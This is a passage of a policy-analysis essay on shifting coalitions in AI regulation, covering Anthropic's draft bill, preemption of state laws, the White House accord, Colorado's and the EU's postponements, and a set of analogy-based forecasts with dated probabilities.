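Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, thought Anthropic's draft AI bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, and suspected that business interests had won. Hashim also argued that the draft might make stopping a dangerous model legally harder than it is today. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged the draft stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others, but "not clearly superior to passing nothing" because of the state laws it would override.

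*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints a reply from Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs. Cimino wrote that the draft put the June framework into legal language for offices that had asked to see it. He said it left out some of what Anthropic wanted, partly because some ideas, such as Amodei's September proposal for slowing frontier AI development, were too new. Mowshowitz answered that a company circulates a bill to show what it is asking for, and that offering this one as late as September was a bad sign. Anthropic also accepted that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

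In June 2025, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei had already written that a federal transparency standard could replace state AI laws, though he called a ten-year ban on such laws far too blunt. Preemption was still awkward for Anthropic because it gave $40 million to Public First Action, and Brad Carson, who speaks for that network, had called preemption of state laws a "generational mistake" four months before the leak.

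Anthropic reversed its position only partly, if at all. It still wanted federal rules, and the draft kept evaluators and some power to block models. But Anthropic was prepared to give up state laws, including parts of a California system it had endorsed, in exchange for weaker federal powers than its June summary suggested. If Anthropic rewrites the preemption clause as promised, the change may not count as even a partial reversal.

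In December, Amodei said that he had not read the text himself and that his team had gone beyond its task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). This is plausible in a large company, but it is also convenient after a backlash. In October, a spokesperson had told Politico that the bill "represents the proposals" in Anthropic's framework, which counts slightly against Amodei's account. He has kept asking for federal regulation, though *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports a chilly reception outside the company.

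### Executives who wanted predictable rules

Many technology investors and executives donated to Donald Trump's 2024 campaign after warning that President Biden's safety policies would crush innovation. By June 2026, executives at leading AI companies were telling Politico that they wanted a formal framework and that Trump's case-by-case interventions were worse than anything Biden had proposed. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) mentions export controls on Anthropic and a government-managed launch of OpenAI's latest model as two of these interventions.

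These companies had expected to be left alone, but they changed position when officials started making decisions about individual products without published rules. A firm in that position may prefer to have a law, even one it dislikes, because officials' decisions would then be easier to predict.

It is less clear which people changed their minds. The industry as a whole backed deregulation and then asked for rules, but that doesn't show that the same people did both. Anthropic, for example, supported some regulation before the export controls. An executive who donated to stop regulation and now wants a federal framework has partly reversed position, while one who always favoured clear rules is only more vocal. The two most prominent donors, Andreessen and Horowitz, kept funding the campaign against state laws through November.

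### Congress: a 99–1 vote and what followed

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee agreed to a five-year version of the moratorium on 29 June, but abandoned the deal about a day later and co-sponsored an amendment to remove the moratorium from the bill. The Senate adopted the amendment 99–1 on 1 July.

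The 99–1 vote exaggerates how many senators opposed preemption. Even Ted Cruz of Texas, the moratorium's main advocate, voted to remove it once he had clearly lost. He still supported preemption, and that December he stood beside Trump as the president signed an order against state AI laws. The vote was a poor guide to what members would do next, as was Virginia's near-unanimous vote for its facial recognition ban.

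Supporters of preemption came back with narrower demands. In June 2026, Obernolte, a California Republican, and Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that would override state laws on the development of AI models for three years, but not laws on how people use them. In return, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and could face penalties of up to $1 million a day. The draft uses the same figures for a catastrophe as Anthropic's (50 people or $1 billion), but it requires a "foreseeable and material" risk, not an imminent one.

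Safety groups welcomed parts of the draft but not the preemption. Carson said it would turn a floor for state laws into a federal ceiling. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised its attention to loss of control but thought it protected too little to justify overriding the states. Trahan's office preferred to say the bill would "federalize" the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, but the draft does not distinguish between federalizing and preempting them.

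Three Democrats, including Trahan, had now endorsed a form of preemption. Every House Democrat had voted against the 2025 budget bill that contained the moratorium, for many reasons besides AI, so those three votes are weak evidence that the members had ever opposed preemption itself. Supporters of the moratorium have shortened the period they seek from ten years to three, but this isn't a reversal, since they still want to override state laws.

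In separate Senate talks, John Thune, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, worked on a plan that would require companies to test for and report catastrophic risks. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, called their bill the most likely route to action in 2026, but reported that Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, had publicly raised concerns about it.

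### How much did the White House change?

The largest federal shift came with a change of president. In July 2023, seven companies voluntarily promised Biden that they would test their models, partly through outside experts. In October he ordered developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. This fully reversed the federal position on that requirement but, as with the new police chief in Santa Cruz, did not require anyone in charge to change their mind.

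Rules for the government's own AI changed less and were only partly reversed. In 2024, a federal memorandum gave people affected by an agency's AI a right to notice, a way to opt out, human review and an appeal. Its replacement in April 2025 removed the notice and the opt-out but kept the appeal and human oversight, as Gaikwad and colleagues describe.

In December 2025, Trump signed an order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold federal money from states. Six months later, the White House had given no sign of carrying out either threat, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). States had introduced more AI bills than the year before, including some from Republicans. Illinois lawmakers almost unanimously passed a bill requiring developers to hire an independent auditor to check whether they followed their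 own safety policies.

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page set of voluntary commitments. It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

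This was arguably a real change. Two weeks earlier, Trump had dismissed safety warnings as people "bringing up things that won't happen". Only days before signing, he had wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" (Gold, 2026, *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*). The accord treats the risks as serious enough to need outside checks and mentions possible future "laws or regulations". Reuters reported on 3 December that, as a follow-up, the companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, with minimum standards for internal controls due by the end of January.

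The accord is better evidence of continuity than of change. *Trump, Big AI go all-in together* (Basu, 2026) reports that it relies on voluntary safeguards, testing by the companies and third-party reviews "instead of new federal mandates", which is roughly what opponents of regulation had already proposed. When the AI companies called for a slower pace in September, David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, told them to slow themselves down, and the House speaker, Mike Johnson, agreed. Sacks could therefore treat the accord as a success, while Amodei signed it but called it only "a start". The accord also resembles the promises that Biden obtained in 2023, though he followed those with an order a little over three months later.

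By the definitions used here, the White House did not reverse its position in September, because it opposed binding federal rules both before and after the accord. The June interventions, in which the government restricted particular companies against their will, were arguably a bigger departure. But they did not reflect a change of view about legislation, and the White House still wanted Congress to override state laws that it considered excessive.

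### Colorado and the European Union

In May 2024, Colorado passed the first broad American law on AI discrimination. It would have required companies that built or used AI for important decisions, such as who gets a job or a loan, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Governor Jared Polis signed the bill but published his reservations and asked the legislature to improve it before it took effect. In August 2025, legislators postponed the law until the end of June 2026, and in May 2026 they replaced it, so the original never came into force.

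The legislature partly reversed its position, since it gave up its own law but still chose to regulate AI. Polis hardly changed his, because he had been on record with his doubts since the day he signed the law.

Federal pressure may have contributed, since Trump's December 2025 order singled out Colorado's law for criticism. But it can't explain everything, because Polis had asked for changes eighteen months before the order, and Illinois passed a new law despite it. An Associated Press report describes a wider retreat by state lawmakers from broad rules on bias, which governors had seen as too hard on the industry, to narrower ones. So the states became more willing to regulate AI while giving up some of their most ambitious rules.

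The European Union made a similar retreat. Its AI Act became law in 2024, and most of the duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit and policing, were due to apply from August 2026. In July 2025, dozens of European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year delay. A spokesperson for the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, answered that "there is no pause". Four months later, the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk duties until as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. Amendments to the Act postponed the duties in 2026.

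The Commission said that the technical standards companies needed weren't ready. This was true, but the standards had already been running late for some time when the spokesperson ruled out a delay, so lobbying and worries about Europe's competitiveness probably explain more of the change. The reversal was partial, because the Commission kept the law and made its start conditional on better preparation. It is a clearer example of a changed position than Washington's, because Ursula von der Leyen was Commission president both when the Commission proposed the law in 2021 and when it proposed the delay. The delay did not affect the Act's existing ban on predicting crime from someone's profile alone.

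### Who held still

The firmest opponents of regulation hardly changed position, even when their allies did. Trump, Sacks and Johnson all rejected calls for binding limits in September 2026, and the venture capitalists behind Leading the Future did not change their demands after losing their most competitive races. These opponents say they want one federal law rather than no rules, but they have consistently fought state laws.

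Some Republicans were less consistent. Mike Rogers, a Trump ally running for the Senate in Michigan, said in September that Amodei's warning had convinced him that "we must slow down development". A pro-AI group still spent about $1 million to help elect him, but he lost. Whether he reversed his position depends on what he had previously said about the pace of development.

Privacy and civil rights groups also kept their positions. EPIC, which urged New Orleans to keep its facial recognition ban in 2022, has contested every federal attempt to preempt state AI laws since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC has no AI product to protect, and its view that states should be free to regulate doesn't depend on how well any model performs.

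Advocates of a pause have become more demanding. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month halt to training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. In October 2025, the institute called for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe and strong public support for building it. Elon Musk, who signed the first letter, did not stay with the cause and announced his own AI company, xAI, four months later.

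Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September 2026 to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development, with prison terms of up to 20 years for violations. Sanders was still calling for a ban in early December. In November, Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. He hasn't withdrawn the broader bill, so he seems to be choosing what to try first.

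## What do the earlier reversals predict for AI governance coalitions?

Using Santa Cruz or the Pretrial Justice Institute to predict what Anthropic or Congress will do is forecasting by analogy. Researchers have tested this method, with modest results.

### How well do analogies predict decisions?

Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, gave people descriptions of eight real but obscure or disguised conflicts and asked what the parties had decided. The conflicts included a nurses' strike, a hostile takeover and countries preparing for war. Each had three to six possible outcomes, so guessing would have been right 28% of the time. Experts were right 32% of the time and students 29%. People surveyed about the method had expected experts to be right 45% of the time. Experts with less than five years' experience of managing conflicts did slightly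 better than those with more.

In *Structured analogies for forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2007) had experts work more methodically. Each expert listed similar past cases, rated how similar each one was, and matched its outcome to a possible outcome of the new conflict. An administrator then derived forecasts from these answers, and they were right 46% of the time. Among experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one, the figure was 60%. So a careful analogy is much better than an expert's hunch, but it is still wrong about half the time.

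The gain may be smaller for ordinary policy. Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues (2014), in *Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events*, asked experts to predict the take-up of two government schemes, a subsidy for student laptops and internet-safety training for parents. Listing analogies improved accuracy by an average of 8.4% over unaided judgement. Five experts who met and argued until they agreed did 54.4% better, but they had also listed analogies, and one group of five is very little evidence. Green and Armstrong had found that collaboration didn't help.

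Forecasters can also pick the analogy that suits their conclusion. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), nuclear models appear to dominate proposals about catastrophic risk from AI, while the European Union's AI Act borrows from product safety law. A forecaster who starts with arms treaties will probably expect different coalitions than one who starts with product safety.

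### What do histories of restraint add?

Matthijs Maas, in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), collects cases where people delayed or gave up a promising technology. These cases include most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states began or considered. People tend to overlook them because unbuilt weapons leave little trace, so restraint is probably more common than it looks. But restraint was easier when a technology had no profitable uses during its development and a single institution controlled it, and neither is very true of AI.

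AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* examines geoengineering, nuclear power and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. Social norms, often backed by regulation, held back all three despite potential benefits worth many billions of dollars. One reason is that people blame regulators for approving something harmful but rarely for blocking something useful. Investors in AI plainly expect to capture its benefits, but it's less clear that any one company could have done so with these three technologies.

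### Do groups give up instruments before goals?

In the earlier reversals, coalitions mostly kept their goals when they stopped supporting a tool. The ACLU of California and Silicon Valley De-Bug abandoned SB 10 but still wanted to end money bail. The kidney societies replaced an equation without changing what they wanted it to measure.

The Pretrial Justice Institute fits worst, because its growing commitment to racial justice seems to have changed its goals before it stopped supporting the tools.

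We have to classify each group's beliefs now to avoid relabelling them after the fact. The Alliance for Secure AI's opposition to preemption looks like a bargaining position, because it objected that the draft federal bill offered too little protection in exchange. For EPIC, the privacy group, the states' freedom to regulate looks much more like a goal. If either group accepts preemption, we expect the alliance to do so first.

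### Do changed terms and allies matter more than studies?

This rule does not hold in general. Of 13 reversals between 2014 and 2022, new evidence was a main trigger in six, and changed terms or pressure from allies in three. Excluding the two of those six that involved a scandal rather than a study (wrong scores for teachers and secret searches by police) still leaves four driven by new evidence. The kidney societies fit the rule worst, since they changed their equation after testing the alternatives.

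The reversals support a narrower claim, that some supporters leave quickly when the terms change. The ACLU of California turned against SB 10 within a month of the amendments, and Mountain View ended its Flock contract about three weeks after shutting off the cameras. But some of SB 10's sponsors still backed the law in 2020.

Opponents of a law may also help shape how it is carried out. Upturn's *Comments to California Judicial Council on S.B. 10 and Pretrial Risk Information* called the law's text "disheartening" but still advised the state on the rules for carrying it out. AI safety groups that lose a fight over a federal bill will probably do the same.

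### Do shocks bring reversals together?

The companies' announcements in June 2020 fit this well, and so does German nuclear policy. *Efficacy of AI Activism* recounts that a centre-left government decided on a slow phase-out, which Angela Merkel's government undid with a 2010 law that extended the plants' lives and offered energy companies about €73 billion in extra profits. After the Fukushima meltdown in 2011, Merkel reversed course amid huge protests and a threat from the Greens in state elections. Germany closed its last plants in 2023. The essay's author had joined AI protests and spent only a few hours on each case, but the sequence of decisions is well known.

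Opposition to a technology can grow after a shock that has little to do with it. *Go Mobilize*, a longer study of genetically modified (GM) crops by the same author, draws on 70 to 80 hours of research and a survey of six historians. It reports that opposition in France rose from 46% to 65% between 1996 and 1999, after mad cow disease and the cloning of Dolly the sheep. Neither had much to do with GM food, but campaigners had been raising doubts about it since the 1980s and were ready to use the public's alarm.

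Warnings from prominent people have much less effect. *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies*, in Harvard International Review, points out that AI development seemed to speed up after the 2023 open letter asking for a pause.

The wave of Flock cancellations in August 2026 fits worst, because no single big shock set it off. Shocks can also push the other way, as the murders in New Orleans did in 2022. These cases therefore support only the weaker claim that a big shock usually produces a cluster of reversals, and a forecaster has to say in which direction.

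### Which reversals last?

The fourth idea, that a reversal tends to be undone unless a law, a substitute or a stable majority protects it, is too pessimistic. Of the 13 reversals, only New Orleans's has clearly been undone, and IBM's has been partly undone. Amazon's reversal fits the idea worst, because it had none of these protections and the company's limit on police use has lasted more than six years.

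A law isn't reliable protection either, as Virginia's short-lived ban showed. Of twelve well-known American bans and moratoriums from 2019 to 2021, at least three were no longer in force by January 2023. Europe halted new GM approvals from 1999 to 2002 without a formal ban, because several national governments were determined to block them. In 2018, European farmers still grew less than 100,000 hectares of GM crops, compared with more than 70 million in the United States.

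Whether somebody with power still wants the tool seems to matter more. The New Orleans police still wanted their tool, while Amazon could do without selling face matching to police. Rules can also become routine. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites seat belt rules, building codes and pesticide regulation, which industries absorbed while continuing to innovate.

### Will companies keep their promises?

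One can roughly apply Green and Armstrong's method to the voluntary White House accord that six AI companies signed in September 2026 by comparing it with four earlier promises about facial recognition. The similarity ratings are rough judgements based mostly on how close each promise came to the company's main business.

| Promise | Similarity (0–10) | Kept for 15 months? | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
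| Axon, no face matching on body cameras (2019) | 6 | Yes | Police trial began in December 2025 |
| Amazon, no police use (2020) | 4 | Yes | Kept, at least publicly |
| IBM, no general-purpose products (2020) | 3 | Yes | Partly undone in 2023 |
| Microsoft, no sales to American police (2020) | 3 | Yes | Kept, at least publicly |

The accord will be 15 months old at the end of December 2027. All four promises lasted that long, so a formal withdrawal by then would be surprising. Axon, the closest match, is less encouraging over a longer period. If the accord fails, the failure will most likely resemble IBM's partial return, with a company remaining a signatory but deciding that the accord doesn't cover some product or test.

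### Five dated expectations

The percentages below are rough judgements based on a handful of cases, so the difference between 60% and 65% means very little. The deadline for the first two predictions is the end of the new Congress, which will sit from January 2027 to January 2029. An "incident" here means an event that kills more than 50 people and that official investigators blame on an AI model.

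| Expectation | Deadline | Chance | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one AI safety group that opposed the 2026 preemption drafts endorses a federal bill overriding some state laws, and still wants binding rules for developers | 3 January 2029 | 60% | No group accepts the trade, or one gives up on binding rules first |
| If sponsors weaken the outside checks in a company-backed federal bill, or widen its preemption, at least one advocacy group withdraws its endorsement within 60 days and at least one keeps it | 3 January 2029 | 65% | All the endorsers stay, or all leave |
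| If there is an incident, at least two of the accord's six companies restrict the kind of product involved within 30 days | Incidents up to the end of 2028 | 70% | One company or none acts in that time |
| No company formally withdraws from the accord by the end of 2027, but at least one narrows or drops a commitment by the end of 2029 | 31 December 2029 | 65% | An early withdrawal, or all six still meeting the original terms |
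| If an American legislature passes binding AI rules within six months of an incident, it repeals, replaces or postpones them within two years | Rules passed by mid-2029 | 40% | Several such rules, nearly all of them intact after two years |

The second expectation applies only if at least two advocacy groups have endorsed the bill. The 30-day limit in the third expectation is based on events in 2020, when IBM, Amazon and Microsoft all acted within 17 days of George Floyd's death. The companies that would lose the least revenue will probably act first.

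The 40% estimate in the last row starts from a base rate of 25%, because three of the twelve bans disappeared quickly. The estimate is higher than the base rate because AI developers have more money and more customers than the makers of facial recognition did. Colorado and the European Union also postponed major AI rules before they took effect, though neither had passed them in response to a disaster.

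### Too few cases, and the wrong ones?

The record contains only thirteen reversals and leaves out thousands of organisations that never changed position, so the cases make reversals look more common than they are. The chance of any particular group changing sides is probably lower than they suggest. Maas's point about forgotten restraint is a reason to raise the estimate, but it concerns technologies that nobody built, so it is less relevant to groups arguing over a bill.

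Most of the cases are also American and local. A city council can cancel a contract in one meeting, while a federal bill usually needs 60 Senate votes to end debate and then the president's signature. Congress will therefore probably be slower to turn against AI than the cities were to drop Flock, and slower to repeal any law it passes.

In the European GM case, national governments could set their own rules, and these differing rules led companies to support common European ones, which turned out strict. American AI companies also want one set of rules instead of fifty. But the strictest European governments could block a weaker common standard, while American states have no such veto over Congress. Differing state laws therefore make a federal law more likely without making it stricter.

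The focus on policing also matters because fear of crime helped bring facial recognition back, and AI regulation has no exact equivalent. Fear of falling behind China could have a similar effect, however.

### How does AI differ?

AI is general-purpose, so a company can give up one use of a model and keep selling it for everything else. For coalitions, the main effect is probably more partial reversals and fewer full ones. *Efficacy of AI Activism* argues that general-purpose technologies can be delayed for a long time, even if, as the AI executive Mustafa Suleyman claims, they spread by default and nobody has held one back for good. The Ottoman Empire, for example, had no printing press until 1727. The essay adds that a handful of huge companies build the most advanced AI, whereas individual inventors developed many earlier technologies.

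The public also uses AI directly. GM seeds offered shoppers almost nothing, so voters lost little when they were banned. Many people would miss a chatbot, which makes broad bans less likely and easier to undo. But a company under pressure may remove a harmful feature quickly, since consumer products tended to be abandoned faster in the campaigns Johnson and colleagues studied.

National security concerns make a government less likely to restrain its own industry unilaterally. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) argues that a country that holds back alone may lose its lead to a foreign programme. A mutual pause could benefit both sides, but it holds only while each country still has time to respond if the other secretly advances. Other considerations sometimes outweigh security, however. Sweden was capable of building nuclear weapons by the late 1950s but gave up its programme in 1968, partly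 because of the cost and public opposition.

In 2023, *Go Mobilize* cited the AI industry's modest lobbying as a reason for optimism about protests. Biotechnology companies, by comparison, had spent more than $140 million on American lobbying from 1998 to 2003. The comparison is now out of date because AI-focused super PACs spent about half that amount on the 2026 elections alone. Political spending should make binding rules weaker and postponements more common. But the effect is smaller than it looks, because some of the largest sums came from supporters of regulation, and Germany closed its nuclear plants despite €73 billion in expected profits.

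A coalition might also change its mind about AI too late to matter. A city can switch off its cameras whenever it likes, but governments would need certain measures to restrain AI development. *The Closing Window* (2026) lists keeping large clusters of AI chips in monitored data centres, tracking new chips closely, and limiting some research. If governments have lost the means to do this by the time a coalition reverses, the reversal could have little effect, even if the forecast of what the coalition would say was right.

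### The case for making no forecast

A sceptic could accept all of this and still refuse to forecast. *Long range subjective probability* (2016), which reviews the political scientist Philip Tetlock's years of testing experts' predictions, reports that experts had trouble beating the simple assumption that policy would keep changing at its past rate, and that their accuracy fell the further ahead they predicted. AI is also changing much faster than bail or policing did. Adding percentages to forecasts might only make guesses look scientific. INFORMS's *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* quotes a warning that experts' unaided predictions "lead people into false confidence".

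The sceptic is probably right about anything much beyond 2029. But people who plan a campaign or draft a bill have to assume something about where their allies will stand over the next two years. The usual assumption, that no one will change position, is also a forecast and often a good one.

Assuming that coalitions won't change is also the right baseline for judging the five expectations. If that assumption turns out to be more accurate, the earlier reversals were a poor guide. The clearest test would come if sponsors rewrote a company-backed bill after advocates had endorsed it, because the SB 10 case predicts that the coalition would split and the no-change assumption predicts that everyone would stay.
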